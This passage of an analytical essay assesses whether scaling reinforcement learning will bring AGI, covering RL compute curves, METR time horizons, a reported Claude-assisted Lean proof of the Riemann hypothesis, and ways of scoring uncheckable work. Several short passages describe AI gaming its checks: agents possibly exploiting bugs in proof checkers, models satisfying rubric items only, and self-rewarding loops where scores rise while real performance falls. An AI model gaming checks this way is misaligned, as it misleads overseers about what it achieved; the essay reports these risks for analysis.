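Ord and Amodei also disagree about pretraining. Ord writes that its scaling had stalled, while Amodei told Patel that it still gives Anthropic gains. If Amodei is right, progress doesn't depend on RL alone, and Ord's calculation matters less.

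### Curves with a ceiling

The best public data on RL scaling come from Meta and several universities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They trained models on math problems and regularly measured the pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

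R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table uses made-up values of R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
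|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.37 | – |
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 40,000 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 80,000 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Near the midpoint of an S-curve, each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of ability, so measurements from that stretch alone would look log-linear. Amodei's statement could therefore be true even if ability has a ceiling. Ord also presumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle of a larger S-curve.

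Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one RL run, and the pass rate followed the curve's prediction up to 100,000. This makes RL much easier to plan, but the forecast covers only one doubling of compute, so it doesn't show that anyone can predict the result of using 1,000 times more.

The ceiling depends on the training method. Different chips used slightly different calculations to generate answers and to train on them, and the mismatches disturbed training. When Khatri and colleagues did the last step at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This fits Amodei's hypothesis, since numerical stability is on his list. But it counts against the idea that technique hardly matters, because a company using the lower-precision method could not have reached 0.61 with any amount of compute. Many other well-known techniques changed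 only how fast a model approached its ceiling.

These ceilings also apply only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues used more compute by repeating the same 52,000 or so problems, whereas Amodei's list also includes more and broader data. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), notes that a larger model in the same study needed only a sixth of the RL compute to match and then pass the one with 8 billion weights. This weakens Ord's forecast, because it shows that a company can get more from RL by improving the underlying model.

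In the newer study *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the shape of the curves. They treat answering as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. RL makes the model more likely to choose strategies that earn rewards, and they prove that an S-curve and a log-linear line both approximate the resulting progress over limited stretches. Intuitively, once a model nearly always picks a strategy that works, RL can do little more to improve its choices. When they used the early part of their own runs to predict the rest, the accuracy depended on the training data and the subject of the test. An accurate forecast in math is therefore weak evidence that forecasts in other fields will be accurate.

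### Why a pass or fail carries so little information

RL is expensive partly because a model writes a long answer and gets back only a pass or a fail. Information theory gives the most such a result can convey, on average, for a success rate p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
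|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

When a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a failure provides almost no information because it was nearly certain in advance. A success provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts on average. In the extreme case, every answer in a GRPO group is wrong and the group provides no training signal.

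Pretraining gives feedback on every token, or piece of text. In the main experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one RL attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens. If each token in pretraining yielded one bit of information, a text of that length would yield about 14,000 bits, compared with at most one for the RL attempt. Ord similarly estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

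Longer tasks provide less feedback per unit of computing power. An agent that works through millions of tokens on a software project may get a single pass or fail at the end. Developers can get more feedback from the same computing power by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, or by scoring intermediate steps if a program can check them.

But some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from predicting text concerns wording, whereas a single bit about whether a proof works may be just what it needs. Ord himself notes that RL, unlike imitation, has a record of taking systems past the human level. RL needs a lot of computing power because it gets little information, but that doesn't limit how far it can go.

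### Tenfold growth a year

Whether companies can pay these prices depends on how fast compute grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, from three yearly factors:

- Hardware improves, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute.
- Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times.
- Algorithms improve, so the same result takes about a third of the compute.

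The three factors, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10. They stress that each factor is uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the gain from algorithms at a factor of 6 a year, rather than 3, which would double the total to 22.5.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a log-linear curve gives the same gain in score every year. Ord calls a millionfold increase impossible in the foreseeable future, but effective compute would grow that much in six years if the trend held. However, researchers measured the algorithmic gains mainly on image recognition and language modeling. Khatri and colleagues show that RL recipes are improving too, but nobody has established that they improve threefold every year.

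Growth in spending will probably slow first. If a company's annual spending kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would go from $10 billion now to about $95 trillion in ten years, close to the world's annual output. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post on the pace of AI progress, forecasts that spending growth will reach its limit soon after 2030, when further growth would cost trillions of dollars.

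If spending stopped growing but the other two factors continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. On a log-linear curve, progress would continue at about 62% of its former speed (log 4.5 / log 11.25).

The factors may not be independent, however. Some algorithms show their advantage only at large scale, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that researchers would stop finding them once training runs stop growing. If algorithms and spending both stalled, progress from hardware alone would be about a sixth as fast as before. AI that does research could counteract this slowdown, as later sections discuss.

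Cheaper compute also matters for claim 4. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold each year, even if spending did not grow. A job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If low cost is enough to make organizations hand over decisions, they could do so without any further gain in AI's ability.

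Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether exponential growth in effective compute will make ability grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between. The answer depends partly on how ability is measured. A percentage score cannot rise above 100, so researchers need a measure without a maximum to track progress over many years.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of a task as its measure. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then try the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

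chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail reliably at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

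From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and the doublings came faster from 2024. By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR came to regard any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. One reason is that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, January 2026 update).

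METR's newest results appeared on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from the news site The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

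The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

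Multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain some of the fast progress in earlier years, but it can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already past that range.

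A more serious limit is that METR's standard tasks are tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can score. METR compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, because someone who already knows the project would be faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use on their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

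If the gap stayed at 33 times, which is about five doublings, real work would trail the estimates by a year and a half at the current pace. That would delay what claim 1 predicts without casting much doubt on the claim. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, and if that continues, METR's trend will become a poor guide to when AI can take over jobs.

### Whether the recent speed was a one-off

*METR Time Horizons* argues that doublings have been fast since 2024 partly because companies could increase RL very quickly while it was a tiny part of their budgets. DeepSeek, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for its first reasoning model as on pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues, and OpenAI increased RL more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Once RL makes up a large share of training, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicted that progress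 would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

The predicted slowdown has not appeared in METR's main figure. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would put the record a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The newer figure, a work week, is about 40 hours, although it comes from a different set of tasks. This counts against the prediction, but something else may have replaced the boost from RL, such as longer reasoning, larger budgets or help from AI in research.

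The size of the boost is also unclear. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a big increase in RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. He concluded that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. Davidson, writing more than a year later, still attributes some of the speed-up to RL, though he thinks AI's own contribution to research may account for most of it.

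Some evidence for a slowdown comes from the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that this horizon rose quickly until o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The 80% horizon may matter more for claim 4 than the headline 50% figure, because few organizations would hand a decision to a system that fails half the time.

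The length of software task that AI can complete about half the time would have to double between five and six times to grow from a work week to a work year. That would take about 20 months on the faster trend, which doubles every 3.6 months, and a little over three years on the slower one, which doubles every seven months. By early 2030, on either trend, AI would succeed about half the time at software projects that take a person a year, provided that compute keeps growing and a program can still check the result.

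## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work

METR can track AI progress because a program can score the tasks it uses, and most RL depends on the same kind of score. No program can score a company's strategy, a choice of research direction or a foreign policy. Claim 1 requires AI to handle at least some of this work. Claim 4 is largely about it, because these are the decisions people would most regret losing control of. If training on math and code also improves a model's judgment in such matters, the lack of a score matters little. Otherwise, developers need to find a substitute.

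### Why math and code suit RL

Yang and colleagues point out that in math and code, a program can score huge numbers of attempts without anyone reading them. The scores are immediate and undisputed. The model can also attempt the same problem many times from the same starting point, as GRPO requires.

A company whose business strategy is to enter a new market may need five years to learn whether that was wise, and it can't enter the same market several times to compare the results. Luck also makes good strategies hard to tell from poor ones. Suppose a good strategy succeeds 55% of the time and a poor one 45%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200 trials of each, so a company that makes one such decision a year would need centuries.

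Research decisions can only be partly scored, because a laboratory that backs one approach and drops another doesn't find out what the dropped one would have produced. In politics, two voters can agree on every effect of a tax cut and still disagree about whether it was a success, so no measurement will settle what reward the model should get.

A checker is also useful after training. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never complete a 100-step solution without one. But if a checker tests each step and the model redoes the ones that fail, the model needs only about 111 steps on average (100 / 0.9). A model can therefore sustain a much longer argument in math than in a business plan, where an early mistake may go unnoticed until the money has been spent.

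### How Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis had been the most famous open problem in mathematics since 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by treating each whole number x as if it had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, which gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to n. The hypothesis implies that the true count differs from this estimate by at most about √n times a slowly growing factor. When n is a trillion, there are about 38 billion primes, and √n is a million.

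Alpöge and Claude contributed different things. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then steered the work to the real situation that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument was finished on November 16, about six weeks after OpenAI announced a related result on October 6.

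The proof is based on one by the mathematician Stepanov for an easier version of the problem, which has certain functions in place of whole numbers. Stepanov builds a function that has a repeated zero at every point he wants to count. If the function has at most d zeros, counting repeats, and m of them fall on each of N points, then N is at most d/m, so a large m gives a tight limit. But the method uses calculus to detect repeated zeros, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the ordinary way.

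Using ideas from the simplified setting, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", known operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √X links for a sum over primes up to X, which means a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the line that would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also admits he has little mastery of the branch of mathematics involved, so Claude was doing more than filling in the details of a plan he already had.

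He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, rather than as an ordinary paper. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of math and the basic rules of logic. An argument this long needs that kind of checking, because human referees who missed only one error per million lines would still leave about 17 in the proof.

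Even so, "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, appeared eight days before the announcement and warned that AI-written Lean code needs several tests first. OpenAI had released 722 math papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had run those tests systematically. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied Xena's four criteria to Alpöge's code within a day:

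1. The formal statement has to be the right one. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. The code has to prove that statement, and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several checking programs, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

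Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one of these checkers took under 28 minutes to check the full proof. Another, con-leche, was only a few months old. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes building it when AI had become good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had.

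People have been slower to understand the proof than machines were to check it. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. It also passed all the checks, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). But Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account, 265 pages written with the help of three AI systems, still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved in the text. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." People can still accept the result because they trust the checkers. A board of directors would have no comparable check if it accepted an AI system's strategy without understanding it.

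### Yudkowsky's and Marcus's readings

Yudkowsky responded in a post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he said unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not yet fit for a weapon but was made by a process that might eventually produce uranium that is.

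His case rests partly on how much the proof surprised people. They had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI just solved a famous problem that happened to suit it. The week before the proof appeared, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. These errors are good evidence that people underestimate AI at math, but weaker evidence about anything else. The problem may also have been closer to being solved than forecasters thought. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a draft proof of over 900 pages, written without AI, for months, though by his own account it still has problems.

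"Anything you can definitely test" also covers a very wide range of tests. We can test whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing power, or whether a chip design runs faster. But a Lean checker can check 17 million lines in half an hour, while one of the larger RL runs by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours. An AI system that learns from its own experiments on AI would get far fewer scores for the same money than one that learns from proofs. Yudkowsky is probably right that the method extends to the measurable parts of AI research, though progress there should cost more than in math. Deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to test, and his argument doesn't cover it.

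In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, calls the result amazing but argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide the process.

This is an oddly high standard for AGI. An ordinary person couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis even with Alpöge's guidance. If AGI is defined by comparison with the median human or a well-educated adult, the need for a guide on the hardest problem in mathematics is almost irrelevant to claim 1. It is more relevant to claim 2, because a system better than the best mathematicians shouldn't need one of them to choose its approach. Marcus believes, "as far as I can tell", that Claude would have failed alone, but nobody knows, because the only project had a guide.

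Marcus has a better argument about the tools. Hundreds of people or more spent years writing Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus likens the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and draft letters. Alpöge also describes finding the argument and formalizing it as separate achievements, so Claude's ideas may have depended less on Lean than Marcus supposes.

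Alpöge's specific contributions support Marcus's view more than the fact that he was needed. He saw that two distant ideas belonged together, and he recognized which real problem resembled his simplified one. Lean can check whether a step is correct but not whether it is useful. So the proof is roughly what one would expect if RL had made Claude very good at checkable work while its judgment about where to look lagged behind. Claude's proposal of the √X chain is evidence against that, because it also required such judgment. One project isn't enough to determine how much of this judgment Claude has.

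Such judgment becomes more valuable as proofs become easier to produce. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing mathematics may soon stop being a significant bottleneck. If so, more of a mathematician's work will be choosing problems and explaining results, and there is no checker for either.

### Evidence that skill carries over

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. He said Anthropic doesn't build practice environments to teach every skill, any more than pretraining shows a model every possible sentence. He compared this to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at it helped little with other writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could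 do things it hadn't been trained to do, such as roughly inferring how house prices relate to size from a list of examples. Amodei expects RL to generalize more broadly in the same way as companies move from math competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

Amodei gave Patel no measurements of this generalization, and he had some doubt that models would be able to plan a mission to Mars, make a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or write a novel. In the disappointing case he imagines, models master all verifiable tasks and many others, but not every task. Patel replied that a model might not even automate software engineering in that case, because an engineer's job can include writing memos about a grand vision. Amodei thinks that is the company's job, not the engineer's. They disagreed about what one job includes, but most jobs have some part that is hard to verify, and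 an employer can't dismiss the person who does it until AI can do that part too.

Published experiments suggest that skills transfer, but unevenly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models on science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well at math had not gained much elsewhere. But the training method made a large difference. When they trained a model with 14 billion weights on math alone, RL also improved it in other subjects, while fine-tuning on worked solutions often made it lose general abilities.

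In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models in six subjects. The models easily improved at math, code and science by practicing on other subjects, but they improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only by practicing on them directly. The researchers connect this to pretraining, which includes plenty of math, code and science. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that RL carried a skill over to a new kind of story problem only if pretraining had included some examples of that kind. This moderately supports claim 1, since pretraining data also include a lot of writing about strategy and politics.

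But almost all the tests in these two studies have answers that a program can check. To measure transfer to work that a program can't check, researchers need another way to score it, and if they had a cheap and reliable one, companies could train on it. Researchers usually have experts judge a small number of cases instead.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests research judgment by asking a model to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and comparing its choice with experts' choices. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

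Someone flipping a coin on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the later scores don't show that models are getting worse. But there is also no sign of the improvement one would expect if research judgment rose along with skill at math, even though the rerun took place in the same month as the Riemann proof. The human score is well outside the range of luck. This is one small test in one field, and the experts' choices are opinions about which proposal is better, not records of which one worked, so a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right.

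Weak transfer would weaken claim 2 far more than claim 1. The median human isn't much good at picking research directions either, so a system could lack this ability and still count as AGI on the DeepMind definition, but a superintelligence has to beat the people who are best at it. Claim 4 could still hold if transfer is weak. Developers struggle to train AI to make good decisions when nobody can score them, but customers also struggle to notice the bad ones, and may hand these decisions to AI anyway because it is faster or cheaper.

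### Substitutes for an automatic score

If transfer is too weak, developers can try to train directly on work that has no automatic score. Yang and colleagues sort the ways of doing this into five levels. Training at the higher levels needs less ongoing work from people, but it doesn't necessarily produce a more capable model.

| Level | What scores the attempts | Where the tasks come from | Main weakness |
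|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, test or judgment that people supply for each task | People | Every new task needs more human work |
| L1 | A rubric, reward model or model judge that applies human standards to many tasks | People | The evaluator only approximates what people want |
| L2 | The model's own confidence, agreement among its answers, a stored reference, or results in an environment | Mostly people | Shared mistakes and incomplete tests |
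| L3 | Any of the above | The model generates or selects them; people set broad goals | Tasks may be invalid, too easy, too hard or too much alike |
| L4 | Scores that change along with the model | Tasks that change along with the model | All of them can drift together |

The math training that made DeepSeek-R1 famous is mostly on the lowest level because, although a program did the scoring, someone first had to supply the right answer to every problem. A proof checker belongs on L2, because the same fixed rules can be used to check a proof of any statement. Math is therefore one of the few subjects that can move to a higher level and still be scored reliably.

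**Rubrics (L1).** A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Criteria for a medical answer might include checking for allergies, naming the most likely cause and explaining when to call an ambulance. Developers can write rubrics by hand or have a model derive them from experts' answers. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, trained on conversations with a simulated patient, and a second program wrote the rubrics for scoring them. Rubrics work well where experts broadly agree on what a good answer contains.

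A rubric rewards the features that good work usually has, but work can have them without being good. A rubric for business plans can require a section on competitors, but it can't measure whether the plan will beat them. A model trained on a rubric may learn to satisfy the listed items and little else. Developers of one system, Rubicon, had to add defenses against exploits that kept recurring. Other developers let the rubric change during training so that it can catch new exploits, but then someone has to check that it still measures the right thing.

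**Model judges (L1).** A language model can also compare answers or grade them directly. This helps most when spotting a flaw is easier than avoiding it. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a model to assess proofs written in ordinary language for correctness, completeness and rigor, and rewarded fixes to identified flaws. ZeroGUI, a method for training agents to operate a computer, makes its judge stricter by showing it screenshots of what happened, ignoring the agent's own claim of success, and giving a reward only if repeated judgments are unanimous. If a judge wrongly passed a failed task 10% of the time, three independent judgments would all do so only 0.1% of the time. But repeated judgments by one model are far from independent, so the real improvement is smaller.

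For research or strategy, the judge may not be good enough. As a rough estimate from information theory, a judge who picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, with random errors, provides about 0.03 bits per comparison, against 0.22 bits for one who is right 77% of the time and 1 bit for a perfect judge. Learning from the 60% judge would therefore take more than 30 times as many comparisons as learning from the perfect one. More computing power could make those extra comparisons possible, but it can't fix systematic errors. If the judge prefers proposals that sound confident, more training produces a model that sounds more confident.

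**Confidence and agreement (L2).** Some methods replace the judge with a reward for being confident in an answer or for giving the most common answer among the model's attempts. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 73, but a model answers 71 in five of eight attempts and 73 in the other three. Under GRPO, rewarding agreement gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29, so the model becomes more certain of 71. When the most common answer is usually right, the same procedure makes a model more reliable without human labor. But it can't correct a mistaken belief that most of the attempts share, and a model may have many such beliefs about strategy.

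**Real results (L2).** Results from the world outside the model are a sounder basis for scores. An agent that sells things, for example, can learn from its sales. Such scores don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they are probably the best hope for training AI in business. But the agent can learn quickly only from quick results, so it may learn to raise this week's sales in ways that damage the company's reputation. The model may also exploit whatever an incomplete measure leaves out, as a later section discusses.

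**Self-generated tasks (L3).** One model proposes tasks and another tries to solve them, or one model plays both roles, and the tasks get harder as the solver improves. A good proposer can make training much more efficient, because tasks the solver gets right about half the time provide the most information. In math, the proposer could supply new statements indefinitely, and Lean could check the proofs but not whether the statements are worth proving. Without outside guidance, the process may settle into a narrow range of problems.

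For other work, the model has to generate both the task and its setting, such as a simulated customer, market or negotiation. Yang and colleagues stress that such settings are useful only if actions in them have the same consequences as in the real domain. In a simulated market, the people or model that built the simulator have already decided how competitors respond to a price cut. A model that wins there has learned their assumptions about competition. If those assumptions are wrong, more practice reinforces the model's mistakes.

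At the top level (L4), the model, its tasks and its scores all improve together in a continuing loop. Yang and colleagues describe this level as an ideal, and it is the one that would let AI surpass its human teachers in every field. Its failure is also the hardest to detect from inside the loop. The judge may start to reward whatever the model does while the task generator supplies problems that suit them both, so that scores keep rising while performance by any independent standard stalls or falls. Yang and colleagues would keep people in charge of the goals, the safety limits and independent audits. An auditor can check math by running Lean, but an auditor of strategy or politics would have to wait years for the results and then argue about what they meant.

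## What critics say language models lack

Some critics think the way LLMs learn would keep them short of human ability even if a program could score every task. These critics name five main gaps: LLMs stop learning when training ends, need far too many examples, have a poor grasp of cause and effect, depend on human data, and can't invent new concepts. A gap counts against claim 1 only if AGI requires the missing ability and more training can't supply it.

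### Who would keep the LLM

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the dispute over whether scaling is enough as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone won't settle the dispute. The critics disagree with one another about whether the solution would still contain an LLM.

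Hassabis, who recently moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind, would keep the language model, although he thinks there is a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are missing. Cao would also keep it but combine it with a symbolic procedure. Patel says LLMs can't learn on the job and doubts that anyone will fix this within a few years, but he is optimistic about the longer run. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, believes the age of scaling ended in 2025. Transformer quotes him as saying the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He hasn't disclosed which ideas his company is pursuing.

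LeCun, Silver and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, favor approaches other than LLMs. In his best-known remark, LeCun denies only that scaling LLMs is enough, but his startup, AMI Labs, is building something else. Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for his own startup, Ineffable Intelligence. He is offering an alternative to LLMs but doesn't predict that they will fail, and he wrote that generative language and other forms of AI "will succeed in my absence". Sutton's objection is less clear. Patel, who interviewed him, takes him to mean that companies are scaling the wrong thing, because a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and custom practice environments to learn Excel. Patel adds that Sutton might not put it like that.

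In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025), 76% of 475 researchers considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (TechSpot). More than 60% saw a need for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and concepts (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

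These figures are now out of date. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports an objection made at the time by Francesca Rossi, a past president of the association, that models solved gold-medal olympiad problems but failed at simple arithmetic. Since then, an LLM has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The question was also narrow. Someone who expected LLMs to reach AGI with better memory and tools could truthfully have answered "unlikely", because adding memory and tools isn't just scaling.

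### Learning after training ends

A new employee is often not much use for the first few months, then becomes valuable by learning how the place works. Patel complains that LLMs don't improve this way. More pretraining can't fix that, because most of what the employee learns, such as a client's preferences or the quirks of an old program, is private or doesn't exist until the job begins.

Developers could keep adjusting a model's weights after release, but new learning tends to overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. Developers then train it only on a new example, where (1, 0) should give 3. Training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the output. The model now gets the new example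 right, but (1, 1) gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, and training on both examples together would have found them.

To limit forgetting, developers mix old data with new. *CLaaS* (2026), a system that updates a model's weights from its experience in use, does this by replaying stored experiences. It cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow, so making models larger may not help. Another method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the addition might be the product of a 10,000-by-8 grid and an 8-by-10,000 grid, which together have 160,000 adjustable numbers instead of 100 million. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, where one note can correct a recipe but turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual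 would take an absurd number of them.

Amodei replies that models already learn well without changing their weights. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, and Amodei told Patel that models are "very good at learning and adapting" within a context of a million tokens. He thinks only the cost of inference prevents longer ones. But models lose what they learn this way when the conversation ends, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out. Hassabis also thinks long context isn't enough. According to Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he says agents need memory, consolidation and a way to avoid forgetting. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex absorbs information gradually. LLMs have no mechanism for moving what they learn in context into their weights.

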